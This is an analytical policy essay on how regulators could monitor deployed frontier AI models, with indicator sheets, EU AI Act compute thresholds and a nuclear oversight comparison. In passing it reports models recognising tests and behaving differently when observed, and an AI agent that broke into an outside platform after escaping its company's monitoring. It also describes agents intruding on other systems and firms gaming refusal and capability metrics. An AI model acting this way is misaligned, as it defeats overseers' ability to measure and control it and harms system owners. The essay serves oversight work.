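# Monitoring Frontier AI: The Risk Indicators and Tools Regulators Need

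## What regulators can and cannot see of a deployed frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose means that one model can draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems did one job each. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company trains such a model on very large amounts of data, tests it, and then offers it through its own chat product, through an interface that other firms build on, or as files that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

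Governments have begun to supervise the companies that develop frontier AI models. In the EU, the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, supervises them under the EU AI Act. California and New York passed their own laws in 2025. Supervisors of reactors, banks, medicines and aircraft have agreed-upon measurements and staff who know how to interpret them, but most of this is still missing for AI.

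An indicator is a defined, repeatable measurement that should change when a risk changes, such as the share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that a model completes. A threshold is the value of an indicator that triggers a stated action, such as a second round of tests or a delay to release. Leading indicators move before harm occurs, as the hacking score is meant to. Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as the number of hospitals that lost their computer systems to AI-assisted attacks last year. A regulator needs leading indicators to have time to act, and lagging ones to check whether the leading indicators predicted harm.

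Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in working use. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a March 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests before release cannot replace such monitoring, because a model may answer the same request differently on two occasions and real users bring situations that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result gives regulators little evidence of how it will behave after release.

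A blind spot is a route to serious harm that none of the regulator's available indicators would reveal in time. Relevant data may well exist, but the blind spot remains unless they reach the regulator early enough and in a form it can use.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The harms that most concern regulators go by the name of systemic risk, and two influential documents use that name for different things.

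According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a systemic risk under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, including to products that other firms build on the model. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; offensive cyber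 operations; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also consider other kinds of risk, but its emphasis is on these four.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "systemic risk" for risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It includes two topics under the term, the labour market and human autonomy. This sense barely overlaps with the Code's. Help with a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the Code, but the report classes it as malicious use. A decline in hiring of young writers is a systemic risk in the report but is not among the four listed in the Code. A regulator who starts from the Code will therefore want tests of models, while one who starts from the report will want surveys and employment statistics, and each could believe they had covered "systemic risk". Below, the term has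 the Act's sense by default, because only that sense carries legal duties.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where the Bank for International Settlements uses it for a disruption of financial services that starts with damage to all or part of the financial system and can seriously harm the real economy. The financial concept focuses on how a failure spreads from one institution to the next. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act looks instead at the capabilities of single models. They point out that when newer models push the frontier upwards, an older model can lose its systemic-risk status although people use it exactly as before. They accept that a legislator may have good reasons to put duties on only a few developers, such as clarity or sparing small firms, but they object to making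 this choice part of the definition of the risk. Their objection is a strong one for monitoring, since the most widely used model may deserve more watching than the most capable one.

### Who holds which information

Once a regulator has decided which risks concern it, the information it needs is spread across several kinds of organisation. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this information into three layers.

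Integration and usage information shows which firms build on a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily they use it. Whoever runs the model on servers, called the host, has this information. The host may be the developer or a cloud provider such as Microsoft.

Application usage information describes what happens inside a product: the user's task, the tools the model is allowed to use, and the conversation record. Application developers are the main holders of this information. The host processes the same data, but its customers expect it to keep that data confidential.

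The last layer covers incidents and impacts, which range from a single malfunction or near miss to effects on employment or trust in elections. Companies have some of this information, such as how many requests they refused and how many accounts they closed. Users and people affected by a decision have much of the rest, but they usually don't know that a model was involved. Stein and colleagues expect outside observation to be the better source for this layer.

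One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. Duolingo Max runs on an OpenAI model, so Duolingo knows who the learner is and OpenAI sees the requests. When an application provider uses a Mistral model hosted on Microsoft's servers, three companies are involved.

CV screening, an example from Stein and colleagues, shows why information from a single layer is not enough. A host might notice growing traffic from recruitment firms. The maker of the recruitment software knows that the traffic consists of CVs, which the model ranks. An applicant knows only that they were not invited to an interview. If the model marks down certain names, none of the three can easily establish it alone, and if many employers rely on the same model, the same applicants lose out at all of them. An authority has to combine information from these layers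 before it can trace an effect back to a cause, which is why the paper's title includes the word "interconnected".

The companion essay *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) explained that so little of this information reached governments because nobody had settled what to measure, hosts guarded their data for competitive and privacy reasons, and AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies. Other industries do share data. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, continuously receives anonymised payment data from card providers and publishes the results. Both texts argue a position, and neither demonstrates that linking data would have caught a particular AI harm. The three layers are still a useful guide to who knows what, and they help identify fairly precisely what is missing in each of the five places where an authority sees least.

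### Five places where little shows

The company that built the model is the hardest of the five to see into. Developers use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this use leaves no trace outside the company. It produces none of the user complaints, press coverage, tests by researchers and scrutiny from rivals that a released model attracts whether or not the developer cooperates. Internal models may also run with fewer restraints. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model change experimental code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do.

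A model may have no clear deployment date. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily, connecting it to new tools throughout February. By March it can do considerably more, but the company, which decides what counts as a material change, has not judged any single change large enough to qualify. Authorities see little of this. In the EU, developers must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of any serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. Neither statute defines the "extensive" internal use that is supposed to prompt a company to review its assessments.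 An authority with the power to demand more information would still need to know that the information existed. Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of laws whose limits are largely untested, so oversight may turn out better or worse in practice than they fear.

Use on the developer's own servers does leave data, because every request passes through machines that the developer or its host controls. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to publish, and even the company's view has limits. Anthropic acknowledges, in passages that Rao and colleagues cite, that its usage-analysis tool Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' models. Intent often determines whether a request is misuse, since a toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same sentence. Requiring companies to report figures on misuse would help, but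 Stein and colleagues warn that this could reward a company for detecting less of it. Direct access for the state is not an obvious remedy either, because even Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, write that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom.

Many people use a frontier model only through another product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. The developer, too, does not know how such a product uses its model unless the firm that runs the product monitors this and reports what it finds, a point that Rao and colleagues take from earlier research on developers' transparency. Logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent it from sharing the rest. Employees also use AI through personal accounts that their employers do not know about.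 When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, acts on other people's websites, no standard identifier yet shows whose agent it was.

For downstream applications, regulators are therefore missing the first layer, integration. Stein and Dunlop judged in 2024 that in most cases governments did not know whether their courts and utility companies were using AI. This gap matters most when many firms depend on the same model. Hacker and colleagues describe how one biased model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Without a record of who uses which model, an authority would discover the shared dependence only when it caused a failure.

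Regulators can see even less of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces, and some developers, including Meta and Mistral, have published theirs. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and retrain a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it outside any monitored environment. However, Stein and colleagues point out that when a copy runs on rented cloud servers, a host still processes its traffic. Copies on private machines have no host that an authority could usefully ask for information. For those copies, the first two layers of information are almost empty, and a regulator has only the results of pre-release tests and evidence of any harm that follows.

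Regulators also have trouble seeing harms spread so thinly across society that nobody would report their own share. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who ask how an incident database could record a harm that affects thousands of people but may be unobservable in any one of them. AI companion apps are one example. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these apps have tens of millions of users and report increased loneliness and less social contact among a small share of them. A single conversation with a chatbot would not count as an incident, and although general statistics on health, work and education may show the combined effect of many conversations, they would show it late and mixed with the effects of everything else that changed in those years. To isolate the influence of AI, analysts would also need usage figures by region, sector or age, which belong to the companies.

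### How far the tools have come

NIST's report is the fullest survey of tools that might let regulators see into these five places, and its findings are sobering. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI companies on testing and standards, consulted about 200 outside experts at three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from outside government, and one for 157 members and guests of the center's AI consortium. The center also reviewed research, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. It drafted categories from the first 23, used three commercial language models to generate alternatives from the abstracts, and let workshop participants criticise the result. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and excerpts from the papers into six categories.

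| Category | Question | A gap or barrier that Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers against which to check its outputs |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs fragmented across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little insight into who the users are and what they want |
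| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Downstream effects of open-weight models hard to capture |

Rao and colleagues sort the difficulties that appeared in every category into five groups: trusted methods and tools, visibility, the pace of change, organisations' incentives and culture, and resources. Monitoring costs money, qualified people are hard to hire, and a firm under competitive pressure has little reason to look for problems with its own product.

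The lack of trusted standards is a more serious problem for regulators. Participants had nothing to judge their own monitoring against, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. One study in the review also found that existing international standards and the EU AI Act define an AI system differently. At present, a regulator comparing two developers' monitoring data would be comparing results that each developer produced by its own private method.

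"It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others raised Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, so a company judged by its refusal rate will produce a good one. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the problem lies. Both apply to the five places above, since the easiest figures to collect cover ordinary use on a developer's servers, but not internal systems or private copies.

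Information sharing is also immature. Public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and which incidents they record depends heavily on news coverage. Some participants did not know where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw.

The NIST survey reports what experts said, based on near-verbatim notes from unrecorded meetings, and does not test any tool. Its counts measure how much attention problems received. The table of category-specific problems lists only one barrier for security, partly because shared barriers, such as incident reporting, were moved to the general list. A short list may also mean that nobody understands the area well enough to describe its problems, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of its own catalogue. That catalogue can't be used to cross-check NIST's,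 because it leaves out monitoring and review to keep the task manageable.

The survey's scope is a greater limitation. Rao and colleagues considered only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and left out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI through the economy. Their category of large-scale impacts covers properties of a system that have wide effects, but does not measure the effects themselves. The survey therefore mostly omits diffuse harm. The organisers of the largest workshop also asked participants what their own organisations would find useful to monitor, which may differ from what a regulator needs to know.

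Assessments of governments set an even lower standard than assessments of firms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a state has an official body responsible for monitoring AI risk, an official risk inventory or report, periodic publication, warnings issued since 2024, records of updates, and a public information channel. These are sensible checks, but a state could pass all six without having a single indicator that changes before harm occurs. A participant at the NIST workshops recommended learning from finance because it has refined threat models (detailed accounts of how a harm would come about) and uses them to find indicators. The participant said other sectors were still working towards this.

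## Turning a feared harm into an indicator

"AI-enabled cyberattacks" is too broad a category to measure, because it covers both a clumsy phishing email and a week-long power cut. A regulator first has to define the harm narrowly enough that two officials would agree on whether it had happened. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), which adapts the methods of older safety-critical industries to AI companies, proposes attaching a probability to the harm as well. One of its examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper calls such a limit a risk tolerance and recommends that regulators set it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had stated such a limit when the paper was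 written.

The next task is to describe the pathway, the steps by which the harm would come about. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees, which follow a first failure forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. A short pathway for an attack on a hospital might start with a model becoming able to find unknown flaws in common software. Criminals then get access to the model, its safeguards fail to stop them, they break into the hospital's network, and staff lose access to patient records.

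At most of these steps something measurable changes. The model's score on hacking tasks rises at the first, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards rises at the third, and the hospital can report the last. Measuring an early step gives the authority more time but less certainty that harm will follow. Campos and colleagues suggest linking early measurements to the harm with a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts would say which hacking task a model must complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rises by ten percentage points. Results on a test built from such tasks would then be evidence of risk outside the laboratory. There may be no way to measure the second step, criminals getting access, and the authority should record it as a possible blind spot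 instead of leaving it out of the drawing.

Each indicator then gets its own sheet, which gives the unit and, for a rate, the numerator and denominator. Campos and colleagues, for example, propose counting jailbroken interactions per month, meaning those in which a user got the model to ignore its safeguards. Without a denominator, that count would double if the number of users doubled, even if every user behaved as before. Dividing it by the total number of interactions makes it comparable across months and companies.

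The next lines of the sheet are the source (who produces the figure and who else can check it) and the frequency. An annual figure is of little use for a model that its developer changes every month. The threshold and the action required when it is crossed belong on the sheet before the first measurement, because a company with a finished product will find reasons why a bad result doesn't count. Someone also has to be responsible for the action. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who sign the Code must allocate four responsibilities: oversight of a risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. A regulator's sheet could name the people who hold them. The last line describes how someone could improve the figure without reducing the risk.

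### Is danger rising, and do the safeguards work?

Campos and colleagues call a measurement of danger a key risk indicator and a measurement of protection a key control indicator. The hacking score is a risk indicator, and the share of jailbreak attempts that the safeguards stop is a control indicator. Some risk indicators measure developments outside the company, such as wider use of language models by criminals or new software that makes an existing model more capable.

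An if-then rule pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator. In an example that Campos and colleagues invented, if a model completes 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, its developer must maintain security level 3, a published grade of protection against theft of the model. The rule is meant to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Setting any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold) determines the third. A stricter tolerance requires either better security at the same score or the same security at a lower score. Few safeguards exist against the gravest harms, so in practice developers can mainly adjust how capable their models are. If a developer cannot reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can.

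They distinguish three types of control. Containment limits who can access the model, and deployment controls limit what users can get from it. Assurance processes would provide positive evidence that a model capable of harm will not cause it. By early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model.

A regulator who receives only one kind of figure can easily misread it. If a company blocks 2,000 requests for malware in March and 4,000 in April, attackers may have doubled their efforts, the filter may have improved, or it may have become so strict that it now blocks students of computer security. Running a fixed set of attacks and a fixed set of harmless requests against the filter each month would distinguish between these explanations.

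Developers' safety frameworks are weak on controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 6% for its control indicators overall and 13% for those on containment. The developer promised "rigorous" security for more capable models without defining "rigorous". It also scored each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards. The second score could have served as an indicator, but the developer set no maximum for it.

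Setting that threshold well is the hard part. Campos and colleagues concede that it is difficult to link a test score to a probability of harm with current methods, which is why their Cybench rule is fictional. For now, such thresholds rest on expert judgement, and an authority should publicly name the experts it relied on.

### Four tests of an indicator

A complete sheet can still describe a bad indicator. The first thing to check is validity, which means that the figure changes when the risk changes and not otherwise. An indicator is reliable if two competent teams measuring the same model in the same month would get similar figures. It is timely if it gives enough warning for the planned response, so four weeks' warning is too little for a response that takes eight. Finally, it resists gaming if a company can't improve the figure without reducing the risk.

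An indicator that does well on one test often does badly on another. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives two examples. An authority can reliably measure the computation used to train a model, but that figure may be a poor proxy for risk. Statistics on how people use the model may capture risk well but be hard to obtain.

The streetlight effect pushes authorities towards figures that already exist, especially when an office owes its minister a report by the end of the quarter. The best defence is to draw the pathway to the harm before asking what data companies have. Officials who start from the data tend to draw a pathway that includes whatever those data measure.

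After the authority chooses an indicator, companies may improve their scores without reducing the risk, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. If the authority judges companies on refusal rates, the easiest way to raise them is to refuse harmless questions too, so a high rate is no longer a sign of a careful company. In tests of dangerous capabilities, companies want a low score, and they can get one by testing half-heartedly, for instance without the tools that a determined criminal would connect to the model. Campos and colleagues therefore ask testers to put in as much effort as the likely attackers would. An authority can also keep some test questions secret, have outsiders run the test, or track a second figure that the same trick would make worse. For refusals, that figure is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down.

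### The indicators already in law

The EU AI Act contains one indicator that fills in nearly every line of the sheet. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage, the count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including initial training, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission and take on extra duties, though it can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

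This quantity, known as compute, has real strengths. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that a few chip manufacturers dominate the supply and that suppliers can deny compute to buyers. Compute has also predicted quite well how closely a model fits its training data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers it to test results as the main threshold, arguing that no set of tests can cover every risk of an advanced system. That argument has some force, because compute is one of very few figures a regulator could have before a model exists.

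The figure does much worse on validity. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of this progress that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. If the factor is r, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^25/r^t after t years. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the fast one. Either way, a model with the same capability would fall below the threshold, and the estimates are too far apart for a legislator to know how quickly to lower it.

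Developers keep spending more on training, so more models pass 10^25. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules warned of this in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, but the threshold is fixed, so it will cover more and more models that don't meet the definition. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also exempt more models that can do harm, even if they are no longer at the frontier.

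Lowering the compute threshold also has drawbacks. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute that several harmful campaigns would need with the compute used for ordinary work such as detecting spam, transcribing calls and predicting protein structures. It concluded that a limit low enough to block small harmful systems would disrupt much legitimate activity. The paper considers restrictions on access to compute, such as export controls. A duty to notify an authority would burden a protein laboratory far less than losing its chips, but the authority could hardly read thousands of notifications.

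The threshold also ignores computation after release. Inference is the computation that a model performs each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that might need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason at length and try many answers. The Act would presume systemic risk only in the first case. None of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviewed attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute), in which each tenfold increase in either kind of compute adds a fixed amount. This measure might be more valid, but somebody would have to justify the weights a and b, and the amount of inference depends on how each customer uses the model.

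Developers can also stay under the threshold by reusing earlier work. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It also quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out where people use a model. Hacker and colleagues point out that a small system in critical infrastructure may fall below the threshold while a huge one that few people use exceeds it.

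For these reasons the California report advises against using training compute alone, and that seems right. Compute gives an authority an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine, but the authority cannot determine from it how dangerous those models are.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, and the number of business and end users. Most of these have no unit or threshold. The exception is the number of business users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues for the Commission's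 Joint Research Centre, explains that the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once a developer has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Röttger and colleagues propose making reach a proper indicator by having large developers report monthly user numbers. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. They are concerned with harms from ordinary use, where a slight political or cultural bias, repeated in millions of conversations, may shift what a society believes. They consider such harms less severe than those of frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already happening. With user numbers, a regulator could see how many people a biased model could influence, but not whether the model is biased. A regulator relying on these numbers would also overlook a model with few users in a place where failure could cause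 serious harm, such as a power grid, which the study does not cover.

The current system does not provide everything Recital 111 calls for: thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, regular adjustment of the compute figure, and benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission can change the figure or add thresholds through a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers the Act gives it. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force.

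### Tiers, scenarios and forecasts in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice comes closer to the full procedure, but leaves most of the work to developers. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer writes scenarios for each systemic risk and uses them to model how the harm could occur. It then defines risk tiers, or levels of capability, such as "can help a novice with most steps of a known attack". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do, so that there is always a higher tier to monitor for. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that the Code specifies. The developer also describes which safeguards each tier will require, which gives the if-then pair of risk and control.

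A developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The margin has to cover tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get round. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The difficulty is that every developer sets its own limits. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, observes that the AI Office enforces against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects on legal grounds that the Act leaves the content of systemic risk to private companies. Third parties could set the limits instead. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed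 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and 51% to 78%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party limits, with an immediate halt when a model crosses them, would reduce the risk. The survey asked respondents to assume competent regulators and good execution, and fewer than one in ten of them worked in industry.

Lines can also move after a developer has drawn them. Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company count only the danger its model adds to what rival models already make possible. If every company reasons this way, each can loosen its limits because the others have loosened theirs. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions of evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für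 riskante Modelle* (2026).

One of the Code's indicators is a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must explain its assumptions, but it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on estimates it produced jointly with other developers. A March 2026 proposal in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code, would pool these forecasts across developers. A pooled forecast could give the AI Office months to prepare tests or hire specialists, and it would depend less on any one company's optimism or caution.

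Before pooling forecasts, the Taskforce would need to define a common event, such as a stated score on a shared test. If one company's next tier is help for novices and another's is help for experts, an average of their dates is not a forecast of either event. Averaging can also understate the chance that at least one developer will pass the tier. Suppose three developers each see a 20% chance of passing it within a year. The average is 20%, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if their chances are independent, and lower if the three tend to succeed or fail together. A regulator preparing for a new danger needs the chance of the first crossing, so it should ask for each company's distribution. It should also record how accurate past forecasts were, because otherwise a company that wants to postpone its safeguards can keep forecasting a late date without consequence.

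### A worked sheet: agents that act on other people's systems

In July 2026, an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models compromised the AI development platform Hugging Face, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). To get warning of the next such case, a regulator could first define the harm narrowly, as an agent disrupting or taking control of a computer system without its owner's permission. The pathway to that harm might start when a company gives an agent a task and access to the internet. The agent meets an obstacle, looks for a way round it through somebody else's system, escapes the company's monitoring and breaks in. Attempts to break in are the best thing to measure because they come before serious damage and should be far more common.

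The sheet counts episodes. An episode is any attempt to enter, change or disrupt an outside system without its owner's permission. Guessing a password counts, but reading a public web page does not. Linked attempts against one owner within a week count as one episode, so that a thousand failed logins do not outweigh one successful break-in. The company lists episodes that a user asked for separately, because misuse calls for different remedies than intrusions an agent starts on its own. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent. Every figure below is illustrative, and no authority has adopted any of them.

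| Line | Risk indicator | Control indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often do agents act on outside systems without permission? | How often does the company notice? |
| Unit | Episodes per million agent-hours | Percentage |
| Numerator | Confirmed episodes, corrected for those missed | Planted attempts that the company detects within an hour |
| Denominator | Active agent-hours with access to outside systems, including use inside the company | All planted attempts |
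| Source | Company logs, with a random sample for outside reviewers; reports from owners of affected systems | Independent testers, who direct agents at decoy systems |
| Frequency | Monthly; severe episodes at once | Monthly, and after every major change to the model |
| Threshold | 0.5 and 2, compared with the upper end of the 95% range | 80%, rising to 95% when the risk indicator passes 0.5 |
| Action due | Above 0.5: the AI Office requests the logs and an explanation within 14 days. Above 2: the company cuts off agents' outside access | Below the required level: the company repairs its monitoring within 30 days or restricts agents' outside access |
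| Gaming | Weak monitoring; padded hours; contracts that claim permission on paper | Monitors tuned to recognise planted attempts |
| Not covered | Agents running on private copies of open-weight models | Methods of intrusion that the testers did not think of |

Suppose a developer's agents work 40 million hours in a month and the developer confirms 12 episodes. Testers plant 80 attempts, and the developer detects 60, or 75%. If it detects real episodes at the same rate, the true number is about 12 / 0.75 = 16, or 0.4 per million agent-hours. But 12 is a small count that could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The usual 95% range for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, which after the same correction gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 episodes per million agent-hours.

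The upper end is above the threshold of 0.5, so the AI Office asks for the logs. It would not have asked if the sheet had used the central estimate of 0.4. Using the upper end is one way to provide the safety margin that the Code requires, but it causes more false alarms. The company's detection rate of 75% is below even the basic requirement of 80%, so it would have 30 days to improve its monitoring in any case. Because the upper end is above the threshold, however, the company must reach 95% instead of 80%.

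The correction also removes the incentive to monitor less carefully. If detection fell to 50%, the company would notice only 8 of the 16 episodes, and its uncorrected rate would drop from 0.3 to 0.2, an apparent improvement. Dividing by the detection rate brings the estimate back to 0.4, and the control indicator shows the drop in detection. The correction works only if the planted attempts resemble real ones, so testers would have to keep changing them.

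Small developers need a different arrangement. If no episodes are detected in one million agent-hours, at the same 75% detection rate, the upper end of the range is still about 4.9 per million, high enough for a company to be shut down when it had done nothing wrong. At ten million hours, it falls to 0.49. Below ten million hours, the regulator would have to rely on tests and on reports of single episodes.

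Validity is the hardest of the four tests for this sheet to pass. Minor intrusions may be early signs of serious ones, or they may come from clumsy agents that would never do much damage, and there is no long record to show which. A regulator could start to build one by checking, after each serious case, whether the rate had risen in the months before. Because only a handful of companies operate frontier agents, that evidence will take years to accumulate. Until then, the two thresholds are informed guesses that the authority should expect to revise.

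## How nuclear and banking supervisors built indicators with thresholds

American nuclear regulators have scored reactor events dating back to 1969, so they can partly answer whether small mishaps predict large ones. Bank supervisors have comparable figures from dozens of large banks for every year since 2013. Both groups used such records to tie numbers to fixed responses. The nuclear regulators began after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the bank supervisors began after the 2008 financial crisis.

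### Colour bands for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. The process divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones, and tracks numerical performance indicators for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counted 17 such indicators in its account, *Reactor Oversight Process*.

One of them is the rate of unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, and an unplanned one may be the first step of an accident. The formula is:

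scram rate = 7,000 × unplanned scrams in the last four quarters / critical hours in the last four quarters

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, a typical plant is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the scram rate is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year of operation. Three thresholds divide the scale into four colour bands.

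| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | No additional oversight |
| White | More than 3.0 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | The NRC must take specific actions |
| Red | More than 25.0 | The NRC treats the loss of safety margin as unacceptable |

A reactor that scrams three times in a year with 6,000 critical hours has a rate of 7,000 × 3 / 6,000 = 3.5, which is white. With 8,000 critical hours, the rate would be 2.6 and the reactor would stay green. Four scrams always push the rate above green, because even a full year of 8,760 critical hours gives 3.2. Dividing by critical hours prevents a plant from looking safe merely because it stood idle for months. But when there are very few critical hours, the rate can be misleadingly high. A single scram in 1,000 hours would give 7.0, well into yellow. The NRC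 therefore does not rate a reactor on this indicator if it was critical for fewer than 2,400 hours in the four quarters. The minimum of ten million agent-hours on the sheet for agents serves the same purpose.

The thresholds come from two kinds of evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the NRC set the threshold between green and white where 95% of reactors had historically done better, and set the higher thresholds largely to reflect greater risk. A white result therefore means that a plant is unusual, not necessarily that it is dangerous. For some indicators, the NRC set no higher thresholds because it could not tie the indicator directly to risk data. The indicator for unplanned power changes of more than 20%, for example, has a white threshold of 6.0 and none above it.

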